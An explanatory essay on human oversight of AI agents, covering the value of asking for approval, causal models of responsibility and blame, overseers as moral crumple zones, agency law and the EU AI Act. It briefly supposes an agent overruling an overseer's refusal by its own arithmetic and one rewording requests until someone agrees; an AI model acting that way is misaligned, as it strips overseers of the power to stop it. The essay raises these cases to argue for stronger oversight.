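An overseer who can only answer yes or no will guess when she doesn't know. Suppose she knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random. She is then wrong 20% of the time, and asking is worth 6.2. If she can say "I don't know" instead, the agent can fall back on its own best choice, and asking is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. Allowing this answer helps more when the possible loss is 200, raising the value of asking from 3.2 to 5.4.

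This works only if people can tell when they don't know. They seem able to do so to some extent, since judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable in experiments by Carro and colleagues. The agent could ask for a confidence rating and treat a hesitant yes as "I don't know". But neither a rating nor a third button would have helped the person reading the clean log, because she had no reason to feel unsure.

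If the missing answer is a fact, the agent can ask somebody else. If nobody capable is available, it can abstain, as Liaw and Plaut's agent does, as long as abstaining does no harm. Designers can make abstaining more likely to be harmless by keeping such agents out of jobs where stopping is dangerous, such as driving or running a power grid.

### Treating approval as evidence

An agent could treat the overseer's answer as evidence about whether the action is harmful, instead of treating a yes as permission and always acting on it. If the overseer is wrong 20% of the time, her yes lowers the chance of harm in the running example from 10% to 2.7%, and her no raises it to 31%. The agent should do as she says in both cases.

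If the possible loss is 200 and the overseer is wrong 40% of the time, an action she approves still has a 6.9% chance of causing harm. The expected value of acting is about −4.5, so the agent should decline even though she has approved. Asking her has an expected value of −2.6 if the agent treats her approval as permission and acts, and 0 if it treats her approval as evidence and declines. If she approves everything, her answer gives the agent no information, so it must rely on its own estimate.

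Applying the same reasoning to a refusal is dangerous. In the original gamble, if she is wrong 40% of the time, her "no" raises the agent's estimate of the chance of harm only to about 14%. Acting still has an expected value of 1.4, so an agent that follows the arithmetic will overrule her. The same happens whenever the agent believes her error rate is above 0.36, the point at which asking stops being worthwhile. A safer rule is to treat a "yes" as evidence and a "no" as binding. At a 40% error rate, the agent does worse by 0.6 on average than if it ignored her, but she keeps the ability to stop it.

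The agent also has to estimate how reliable the overseer is, which varies with the question. Her approval is evidence only about what she saw and understood. For example, if an office manager approves a thirty-step plan to move files, that is good evidence that she wants the files moved, but poor evidence that tonight's backup will run.

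## How is a harm traced back through the decisions of a plan?

Suppose the agent writes a thirty-step plan, the office manager approves it, and the agent carries it out. The nightly backup doesn't run, and the new server's disk fails the next morning. Somebody had decided that one backup a night was enough. To find out how much each decision mattered, we need to know what would have happened if that decision had been different.

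### Turning a plan into equations

We can answer such questions with a *causal model*, which consists of variables and equations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire as an example. One variable records whether lightning struck, another whether an arsonist dropped a match, and a third whether the forest burned. If either source of fire is enough, the third variable is 1 whenever at least one of the others is 1. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the third variable is 1 only when both of the others are. To test what would have happened without the match, we set the match variable to 0, leave the other equations alone and recalculate. Each equation runs from causes to effect, so setting the fire variable to 0 doesn't change the match variable.

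*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) shows how to build such a model from a plan. Each task gets three yes-or-no variables: whether earlier steps have made the task possible, whether the person or agent assigned to it intends to do it, and whether they do it. The third is yes only if the first two are. In the paper's example, one contractor lays cables for traffic signals and another surfaces the road above them. Surfacing the road first would make the cables impossible to lay, so the model also has a variable for whether anyone surfaces it too early.

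Listing what each task needs can expose a bad plan before anyone approves it. In the office manager's plan, step 25 needs an account that step 12 closes. If the requirements listed for step 25 include an open account, the plan does not meet the paper's definition of a workable plan.

An overseer's approval can be added to this scheme as another task that the risky step depends on. The harm needs its own equation, because the only outcome that Alechina and colleagues model is whether the plan finishes. An agent can finish its plan and still cause harm, for example by deleting the only copy of somebody's research.

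### The deleted files

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, the overseer approves, the agent deletes it, and no backup exists. The agent has no way to delete the folder without approval, so the equations are:

- deletion = approval AND the agent's decision to delete
- data loss = deletion AND no backup

The simplest way to identify a cause is the *but-for test* that lawyers use: a decision is a cause of the loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The data would have survived without the approval, and also without the agent's decision, so both are causes. If an administrator had decided against making a backup, that decision would be a third cause.

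The but-for test fails when two or more decisions were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose two overseers could each have authorised the deletion alone, and both did. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have let the deletion go ahead, so by the but-for test neither approval caused it.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. In the version that Alechina and colleagues use, a set of decisions is a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

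1. The decisions were made and the outcome happened.
2. If the decisions had been different, the outcome would not have happened, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of decisions meets the second condition.

The two approvals together are now a cause, because the data would have survived if both overseers had refused. The variables held fixed in the second condition are called the *contingency*. Earlier versions of the definition allow the contingency to differ from what actually happened, so each approval is a cause on its own, with the other overseer's hypothetical refusal as the contingency.

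Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a story about two children throwing rocks at a bottle to show why a contingency is necessary. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without her throw, yet her throw clearly broke it. Similarly, an agent might delete a folder an hour before a scheduled clean-up would have removed it. If we hold fixed the fact that the clean-up deleted nothing, the folder would have survived without the agent's action, so that action is a cause.

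### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also wanted to distinguish a voter who helps elect somebody 11–0 from one who does so 6–5. Their *degree of responsibility* runs from 0 to 1 and falls as more changes become necessary to alter the result. In team plans, Alechina and colleagues define a participant's degree as the largest value of

*m*/*k*,

where *k* is the number of variables in a cause and its contingency together, and *m* is the number of variables in the cause that the participant controls. Someone who controls nothing in any cause has a degree of 0.

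For the deleted files, the degrees depend on the approval rule:

| Approval rule | Approvals given | Degree of each approver | Degree of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| one overseer must approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two overseers must both approve | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| either of two is enough | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| majority of three | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| majority of three | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| majority of eleven | 11 | 1/6 | 1 |

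The degrees don't add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a fixed total. Adding an overseer whose approval is enough on its own makes each overseer's approval less pivotal without making the files safer. If both overseers must approve, each remains fully responsible. The agent's degree is 1 in every row, so collecting approvals doesn't reduce it.

The number *m* matters when one participant fails in several ways. Alechina and colleagues add a preparatory task to the roadworks, and the surfacing contractor has to do it before anyone can lay the cables. If the surfacing contractor does neither of its tasks, and the cable contractor wouldn't have done its own either, all three refusals would have to change for the road to be finished. The surfacing contractor then has a degree of 2/3 and the cable contractor 1/3. If the cable contractor had been willing, its degree would be 0 and the surfacing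 contractor's would be 1.

### How blame depends on belief

A degree of responsibility is based on the actual facts, including those nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But as far as they knew, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a *degree of blame* of 1/10.

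*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) formally defines the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, calculated in the same way as expected utility. We judge a decision using the probabilities from before it was made.

In the example of the deleted files, suppose the overseer thought there was a 1% chance that no backup existed, while the agent thought the chance was 30%. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1 if there is no backup and 0 if there is one, since nothing is then lost. If the overseer was certain that the agent would act on her approval, her blame is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the agent's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

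The agent's blame is thirty times the overseer's because the agent didn't mention its doubt. If it had told her "there is a 30% chance that this is the only copy" and she had believed it and approved anyway, her blame would also be 0.3. The agent's blame would not fall, so disclosing a risk doesn't transfer blame to the overseer. It lets her refuse, and makes her more blameworthy if she approves.

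A second overseer can lower the blame of the first. Suppose either overseer's approval is enough, and the first thinks there is an even chance that the second will approve too. If there is no backup, the first overseer's expected degree of responsibility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, so her blame falls from 0.01 to 0.0075.

If blame depended only on what people believed, they could reduce their blame by not finding out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose treatment kills a patient because he didn't know about a side effect, and suggest that what he should have known may matter more than what he knew. The same standard would be useful for agents. If the agent could have looked for a backup with a single command, it arguably should have known that there wasn't one, and its blame would then be 1. Someone still has to decide how much checking to expect from the agent and the overseer.

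Alechina and colleagues instead use blame to reflect the uncertainty of an outside observer after the event. If the preparatory work never happened, the observer can't tell from the unfinished road whether the cable contractor would have done its part. If both possibilities are equally likely, the contractor's blame is 0.5 × 1/3, or 1/6. They suggest assuming that people were willing unless there is evidence to the contrary, which reduces the contractor's blame to 0. To interpret a blame figure, we therefore need to know whose beliefs it uses and from what time.

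### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, don't use degrees. They ask how someone's actions were connected to an outcome that wasn't inevitable:

- *Active* responsibility means that their actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever anyone else did.
- *Passive* responsibility means that they could have prevented it, given what everyone else did.
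- *Contributive* responsibility means that they belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed it, and that the rest of the group's actions wouldn't have been enough.

Parker and colleagues illustrate the third kind, contributive responsibility, with three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man guaranteed the result or could have prevented it by stopping, but each is contributively responsible. Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one participant is responsible in this sense.

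When the deletion needs one overseer's approval, she and the agent are both passively responsible for the loss, but neither is actively responsible because either could still have stopped it. If two overseers approve and one would have been enough, each overseer is only contributively responsible. An agent that deletes the folder without needing approval is actively responsible.

Parker and colleagues also define *agentive* versions, which account for what the participant knew. For active responsibility, the outcome must have been certain in every starting situation that the participant considered possible. An agent that deletes the folder without approval but thinks a backup may exist doesn't meet this condition. For the other two kinds, the outcome only had to be possible. An overseer who thought there was a 1% chance that the backup was missing is therefore treated the same as one who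 thought the chance was 99%. Parker and colleagues say that "reasonably likely" would be a more intuitive condition than "possible", but their model doesn't include probabilities.

### Can an agent foresee its responsibility?

An agent can also use these definitions before it acts. Parker and colleagues say that an agent *anticipates* responsibility if its plan would make it responsible in some starting situation it considers possible, for some combination of other people's actions. An agent that plans to delete the folder anticipates passive responsibility for the loss, because there may be no backup and the overseer may approve. It would not anticipate that responsibility if it planned to copy the folder somewhere safe first.

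Anticipation also removes the excuse that somebody else approved it too. Neither of the two overseers is passively responsible after the loss, but beforehand each has to consider that the other might refuse, which would make her own approval decisive. Parker and colleagues prove that if every participant chooses a plan for which they don't anticipate passive responsibility for a harm, the harm won't happen unless it was inevitable. This holds even if they don't communicate and none of them could have guaranteed safety alone.

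Avoiding responsibility for one outcome can make an agent responsible for another. In another example from Parker and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. If both cars move at once, they collide, and each is passively responsible. A car that stays still can't be responsible for a collision, but it is actively responsible for never getting across. The researchers leave the question of how to weigh several outcomes for future work.

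Their plans are also fixed sequences of actions, so an agent can't plan to look for a backup and delete the folder only if it finds one. Because any possibility of harm counts, an agent that followed the rule strictly would rarely act unless it could rule out harm. It could instead calculate its degree of blame in advance, which would be 0.3 for deleting the folder at once and close to 0 for copying it first. But the degree of blame doesn't measure how bad the loss would be, so the agent would still have to compare the expected harm with the trouble of asking.

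### Decisions that depend on earlier decisions

In a longer task, changing one decision may change all the later ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study Markov decision processes with several decision-makers who each see only part of the state. They turn the process into a causal model by treating each decision-maker's policy as an equation that determines its action from what it knows. They represent chance events as separate variables and hold them fixed. This lets them replay a card game with the same shuffle but one different move, and see how every player would have responded.

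One of their examples shows how the standard definition of a cause, the Halpern–Pearl definition, can go wrong. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and a watching assassin then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, with the assassin's action held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

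Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore count an action as part of a cause only if the decision-maker would have had the same information in the altered history. Otherwise, the action belongs to the contingency. They also require the cause and its contingency together to be as small as possible, which rules out the bodyguard's choice.

A second problem is that persistence can lower an agent's degree of responsibility. Suppose one agent deletes the folder at nine and would have tried again at ten if the folder had still been there. A second agent deletes it at nine but would not have tried again. Saving the folder from the first agent requires changing two actions, so that agent's degree is 1/2, while the second agent's is 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency toward *k*, which gives both agents a degree of 1.

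They tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two teams of two bid cards for prizes. Even a five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of cause and contingency. When they looked only at the distinct causes, one player had more responsibility, but most of it shifted to that player's teammate as they took more details into account.

Across 250 games that the team under study failed to win, the standard definitions often counted actions as causes when they should have been contingencies. In half of the six-round games, the Halpern–Pearl definition did this for at least 2 of the team's 12 actions, and the but-for test for at least 3. Correcting these errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 0.5 to 1.12 at most, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Changes this large are not typical, but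 they are big enough to change which player looks mainly responsible.

### Whose model?

All of these figures depend on who builds the model and what they include. Halpern points out that if a model of somebody's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking can't be a cause in it. Similarly, a model of the deleted files that leaves out what the agent disclosed can't show that the agent's silence mattered. If the overseer would have refused after reading about the missing backup, that silence is a cause with a degree of 1 in a model that includes disclosure, so the agent's developer might prefer a model without it.

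The degree also depends on how finely the plan divides the work into tasks. If the roadworks plan had listed laying the cables as two tasks instead of one, the unwilling cable contractor would control two of the four undone tasks, and its degree would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 even though nobody had acted differently.

Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because the two sides can then argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court. This is reasonable when both sides can inspect the evidence, but less reassuring when one company designed the agent, keeps the logs and chooses the variables. Agreeing on the variables when the overseer approves the plan would at least prevent anyone from choosing them later to suit the result.

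Two models can also fit every observed frequency equally well but imply different causes in a single case. Suppose a backup job fails 30% of the time, regardless of the hour, and it failed when the agent scheduled it for nine o'clock. If the job fails because the disk is full all day on some days, running it at ten would have made no difference. If each failure is an independent glitch, the job would probably have worked at ten, and the agent's choice of nine probably contributed to the loss. Both explanations fit the 30% failure rate. Triantafyllou and colleagues had to choose one class of models for their experiments, and they acknowledge that this choice can significantly affect what counts as a cause.

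### The cost of searching for causes

Finding a participant's degree of responsibility may require searching through many combinations of changed decisions, and a plan with 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion of them. Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for team plans in general, so no known method stays fast on every plan as plans grow. The problem becomes easy if there is only one way to meet each task's requirements. A failure then has a single cause, made up of all the refusals, and each refusal's degree of responsibility is one divided by the number of refusals.

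Triantafyllou and colleagues considered only causes and contingencies with at most four variables in total. For the 30 decisions, this leaves 31,930 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. But this limit would miss a cause that involves six voters, as in an 11–0 vote.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, kept the same limit and developed a search that concentrates on promising combinations. In ten-round versions of two card games, an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion simulated steps for a single game of Euchre and 6.2 billion for one of Spades. Their method found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 and 350,000 steps, respectively.

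In a second set of tests, Triantafyllou and Radanovic inferred the hidden chance events from the observed play, drew ten plausible versions and averaged the results. In more than 75% of runs, the largest error in any player's degree was at most 0.25, which is still enough to confuse a degree of 1/2 with one of 3/4. They conclude that some errors are unavoidable, even with unlimited computing power, when the observations contain too little information about the chance events.

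### Agents without a written plan

Many learned agents choose one action at a time without producing a plan, which the method of Alechina and colleagues requires. The approach of Triantafyllou and colleagues needs only the policy, and a neural network can serve as the equation for the agent's choices. In principle, an investigator could restore everything the agent had read before a decision, change that decision, and let the same network continue in a copy of the original environment. The published tests were much simpler, because their players followed short hand-written rules and remembered very little.

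A further difficulty arises if an agent remembers all its actions, because changing an early one changes what it knows at every later step. Under the rule about having the same information, only the earliest changed action can then be part of a cause, and the agent's later ones can only be contingencies. The agent's degree would depend heavily on whether *k* includes those later actions.

Blame is harder to calculate for such an agent because it may never have formed a probability like the 30% in the example. An investigator could get a probability from the network afterwards, but that number might have little to do with why the agent acted. Judging the agent by what its evidence supported is probably more reliable, and requires only a record of that evidence.

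### What to record

A log of the agent's actions isn't enough for any of this. The definitions imply that someone tracing a harm would need at least these records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| the query exactly as the overseer saw it, with her answer | estimating what she believed when she approved |
| what the agent had read before each decision, and any estimate of harm it gave | estimating its blame, and checking whether it would have had the same information |
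| the actions available at each step | knowing which alternatives to test |
| the version of the agent, its random seeds and the outputs of its tools | replaying the run with one decision changed |
| the state of files, accounts and backups at the time | checking whether a missing backup made the difference |
| who accepted or declined each task | telling an unwilling participant from one whose turn never came |

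These records don't show what the overseer would have done if the agent had told her more, because nobody can rerun her decision. She can partly fill this gap by stating a condition when she approves, such as "yes, provided there is a backup". An investigator then knows that she would have refused if the agent had told her there was none. The condition also lowers her blame, as long as she had good reason to expect the agent to respect it. Blame under these definitions is separate from moral or legal responsibility, because the definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and whether they had a better alternative.

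## Does approving a risk make the overseer responsible for the harm?

Moral and legal judgements usually take account of people's intentions and alternatives, unlike degrees of responsibility and blame. Suppose the office manager never saw the agent's thirty steps. She saw only the prompt "Run server migration?" and had ten seconds to choose yes or no. She chose yes, the nightly backup didn't run, and the company lost a day's work when the disk failed. The agent's developer says she gave permission, but she says she had no way to tell what she was permitting.

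### What might an approval change?

One view is that approval transfers responsibility to the overseer. An adult who knows the odds, is free to refuse and says yes has made a decision she had the right to make. If other people must answer for the result, her permission seems pointless. On this view, she also can't excuse herself by saying that she left the details to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knowingly relies on chance and so has to accept being held accountable for the outcome. The transfer view is most convincing when the overseer understands the risk and only she will bear it.

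Another view is that an overseer who approves a risk shares responsibility for the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent usually acts in collaboration with people, including its developers, and that these people are at least partly responsible for what it does. They discuss a Google self-driving car that hit a bus in 2016 after wrongly predicting that the bus would give way. Google accepted some responsibility. It makes sense to hold Google at least partly responsible if the passenger chose the destination but couldn't supervise the car, while Google monitored it and updated its software.

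A sceptic can reply that approving a risk doesn't make the overseer responsible unless she could understand the risk and refuse it, because otherwise she hasn't really decided anything. If a click were enough, a company could protect itself from blame by adding an approval button, and it would have little reason to tell her what the button did.

There is also a case for holding the developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) answerable whatever the overseer does, because they choose what the agent can do, when it asks and what its questions contain. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an AI financial assistant so risk-seeking that it might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. A client who knowingly chooses this assistant takes on some of the responsibility, but Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether a responsible developer would offer it.

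These views conflict less than they seem to. Approval can take responsibility away from the developer only if there is a fixed amount to divide. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) rejects this "pie" model and holds that two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If this is right, an approval can make the overseer responsible without relieving anyone else. Whether it makes her responsible depends on what she was able to understand and refuse.

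### Ten seconds and a one-line prompt

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an overseer needs if she is to reduce risks effectively:

- *causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risks are and what she could do about them
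- *self-control*: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly

They argue that an overseer is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that her oversight is effective if she also has fitting intentions. An overseer who understands a danger but approves it because she wants to go home early lacks fitting intentions, so she is responsible but her oversight is not effective.

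The office manager has causal power only if pressing "no" would have stopped the migration. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that routinely ignores objections. Refusing would also be a pseudo-option if the agent reworded its request until somebody agreed. If silence after ten seconds counts as approval, she loses the power to stop the plan whenever she is away from her desk, whereas if it counts as refusal, she can stop the plan by doing nothing.

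She is much less able to know what she is approving. The box didn't show her the plan, and ten seconds is too short to read a long one. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, she can read about 40 words in that time. A thirty-step plan with 20 words a step would take her two and a half minutes, and noticing that step 12 breaks step 25 would take longer.

Ten seconds is sometimes enough, though. "Delete the folder Holiday 2019? This is the only copy" takes about three seconds to read and tells the owner of the photographs nearly everything she needs to decide. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the decision at hand. She could therefore be responsible for losing the photographs but not for losing the backup, even though she had ten seconds and pressed the same button in both cases.

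A short deadline doesn't remove self-control by itself. When someone hits a factory robot's stop button by reflex just before the robot injures a worker, Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision. Boredom can weaken self-control more. If a job is so uneventful that a normal person can't keep her mind on it, she lacks the self-control the job requires. An office manager answering her two hundredth harmless prompt of the day may be in that position.

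This account makes it awkward for a company to blame a well-meaning overseer. If she was morally responsible, she had enough power, knowledge and control to be an effective safeguard, and the company should be able to show that it provided them. If she was ineffective despite her good intentions, she wasn't responsible. Sterz and colleagues deliberately let the context determine how much knowledge is "sufficient", so people can still argue about that.

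Holding overseers accountable may also make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues suggest that it could backfire if they have to file a report each time they override the system. An overseer who doubts she can explain a refusal may approve the action instead. A company could reduce this pressure by asking for a written reason for approving a serious risk, but not for refusing one.

### Decisions made before the click

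Ignorance shouldn't excuse an overseer who never reads any prompts. Philosophers deal with such cases by *tracing* responsibility to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. One condition, *tracing*, is that designers build the system so that its outcomes can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Baum and colleagues specify that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. The other condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and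 to the relevant facts in its environment.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracing to an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, which pilots normally obey in an emergency. A pilot should check beforehand, or have somebody else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that failure. But if he did his part and the engineers, inspectors or mechanics he relies on failed to do theirs, the responsibility traces back to them.

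Whether the office manager is responsible depends on why she had so little information. If she switched off the detailed view because it annoyed her, she is partly to blame for her ignorance. If her employer set the ten-second limit to speed up the work, the employer is responsible. If the developer gave every customer the same uninformative box, the developer is responsible. All of these can be true at once.

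A company could easily satisfy the requirement of "at least one human" only on paper, by appointing the office manager as the responsible person, recording her name and changing nothing else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent this by insisting that being present in the loop isn't enough. A person whose whole task is to push a button when a light comes on may lack the information or the options to influence what happens.

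### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it.

Elish's term fits a fatal crash in March 2018 that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night. The software detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. At 39 miles an hour, the car covered about 3.5 metres in that time.

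The driver had a television programme playing on her phone. She said she was only listening to it and was looking at a second phone to monitor work messages, as Uber had told her to do. She also thought an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. Federal investigators found that the system would probably have prevented the crash. They named her distraction as the probable cause, and their chair also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged only the driver, originally with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime.

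Some reports concluded that she could have stopped the car in time. Even if she was partly at fault, the crumple-zone complaint is that the blame stopped with her, when responsibility also traces back to several of Uber's decisions. The company gave one person two jobs that both required visual attention. It also relied on her to stay alert on a route she had already completed more than 70 times. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that she may not have been expected to know how attention fades in such conditions, but that Uber should have known.

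An approval box creates the same danger as a driver's seat, but far more easily. The log will record that the office manager pressed yes at 4:52 p.m., but it may not record what information was missing from the box. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Prosecuting people who lacked them is unfair, and the charge may also be hard to prove.

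### Answering for a harm nobody could foresee

Baum and colleagues think that approving individual actions can't be the main form of oversight for an agent that takes dozens of small steps an hour. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines clashes with something or looks unimportant, so the leader might have approved every refusal individually. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision.

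They want the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, to set out its purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. Their argument that she must answer even for unforeseeable harm goes like this:

1. People have duties to guard against certain harms because of their roles. A driver must guard against collisions, and a supervisor must guard against neglecting her students.
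2. Someone who deploys an agent in such a role guards against those harms by writing, checking and revising its instructions.
3. What she must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand.
4. So if a harm of that kind occurs, she must answer for it, even if her instructions were reasonable and nobody could have foreseen how it would happen.

To *answer* here means to give an account to the people affected, which isn't the same as deserving blame. The overseer may justify what the agent did, or admit that it was wrong but offer a good excuse. She might also show that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that her role didn't require her to guard against it. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability*, by analogy with legal offences that don't require intention, recklessness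 or negligence.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so that it makes sense for them to look back and change how they decide. They must also have had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. If a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have predicted, the research leader had no such opportunity and has no faulty policy to correct, so on Shoemaker's view she is not answerable for the leak.

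Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to Shoemaker in earlier work. He accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against a harm, but says the opportunity can come earlier. The reasons against leaking drafts are also reasons to take precautions against leaks. Anyone who could have taken those precautions had an opportunity to respond to those reasons, even if she couldn't have foreseen this particular leak.

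Kiener's reply works well for familiar kinds of harm, but it depends on how broadly we describe the harm. The research leader could guard against "leaks of confidential drafts", but perhaps not against "leaks caused by two updates that nobody had tested together". If the description is broad enough, somebody could have guarded against almost every harm. Baum and colleagues limit this by asking what the principal's role required, though people will often disagree about that too.

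The demand is strict, but it is easier to accept because it is fairly mild. A student who has lost her supervision is entitled to an explanation, though not automatically to compensation, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined her requests. Baum and colleagues also hold the agent's provider (usually its developer) answerable if the principal wrote sensible instructions and the system failed to follow them.

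Their account covers a single person who sets the agent's rules, and they leave organisations and groups of principals for later work. It therefore doesn't directly settle whether an office manager is responsible when she approves an action under rules somebody else wrote. But it suggests that she is less responsible than the people who decided that the agent would ask for approval of a whole migration in one line.

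### Recklessness and negligence

Anyone whose risky decisions could seriously harm other people owes them a duty of care. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to breach it. A *reckless* person knows about a risk and doesn't take adequate precautions. A *negligent* person doesn't know about the risk, though perhaps she should have. Knowingly driving with bad brakes is reckless, and never having the brakes checked is negligent.

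Here is how this might apply to the people around an agent:

| | Reckless | Negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | reads that a folder may be the only copy and approves its deletion without checking | presses yes without reading a clear warning |
| Deployer | knows that overseers can't judge the plans in ten seconds and keeps the limit | never finds out whether overseers understand the questions |
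| Developer | sees the agent schedule jobs on closed accounts in tests and releases it unchanged | releases the agent without testing it properly |

Knowingly approving a risk isn't always reckless, because the risk may be acceptable. But if the overseer approves carelessly after the agent has mentioned the missing copy, they are reckless rather than negligent.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers must test an agent extensively before release to avoid negligence, because its behaviour is harder to predict than an ordinary product's. An overseer can't make up for missing tests by being careful, because she might answer every question sensibly and never learn that the agent tends not to ask the important ones.

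### Who pays under agency law?

Two parties can both be fully responsible for a loss, but the cost still has to be divided between them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) looks for guidance in agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others. He doesn't claim that these rules already apply to AI agents.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law, makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful act if the principal authorised or later ratified it. A comparable rule for AI would make a company liable for a harmful deletion it had approved. However, permission to "delete temporary files" wouldn't clearly authorise an agent to delete a shared folder it had mistaken for temporary files.

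A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests that a similar rule could apply to the organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a company that gave its overseers ten seconds and a one-line description to judge each action might be liable for poor supervision, whether or not anyone had authorised the particular act.

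Under the Restatement, this liability covers only foreseeable harm, so it is narrower than the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so hard to predict. If the limit applied unchanged, a company might escape liability for harm caused by the unexpected behaviour that makes these agents risky.

Agency law could also discourage oversight. Kolt quotes a warning that if liability depends on how much control people have over an agent, operators can avoid liability by not controlling their AI programs. A company whose agent asks for approval would then face more liability than one whose agent never asks.

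Kolt instead considers who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The relevant factors are access to safety tests, the ability to change the agent's design or operation, and the money and technical means to help. The office manager has little of any of these. Her employer was better placed to prevent the harm because it could have lengthened the time limit or restricted what the agent could do, and the developer could have redesigned the question.

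A Canadian case suggests that deployers can be liable even when nobody approved what the system did. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. A tribunal ordered the airline to honour the promise because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, Clatterbuck and colleagues report. A car dealership didn't have to honour its chatbot's offer to sell a car for $1, because a user had deliberately manipulated the chatbot into making it. Clatterbuck and colleagues expected such judgements to vary until clearer rules on agents emerged.

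### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
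- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These articles place duties on the provider and the deployer rather than on the person who approves the action. That fits the view that the overseer's approval doesn't relieve the provider or deployer of responsibility, although the articles don't settle who must compensate the victims.

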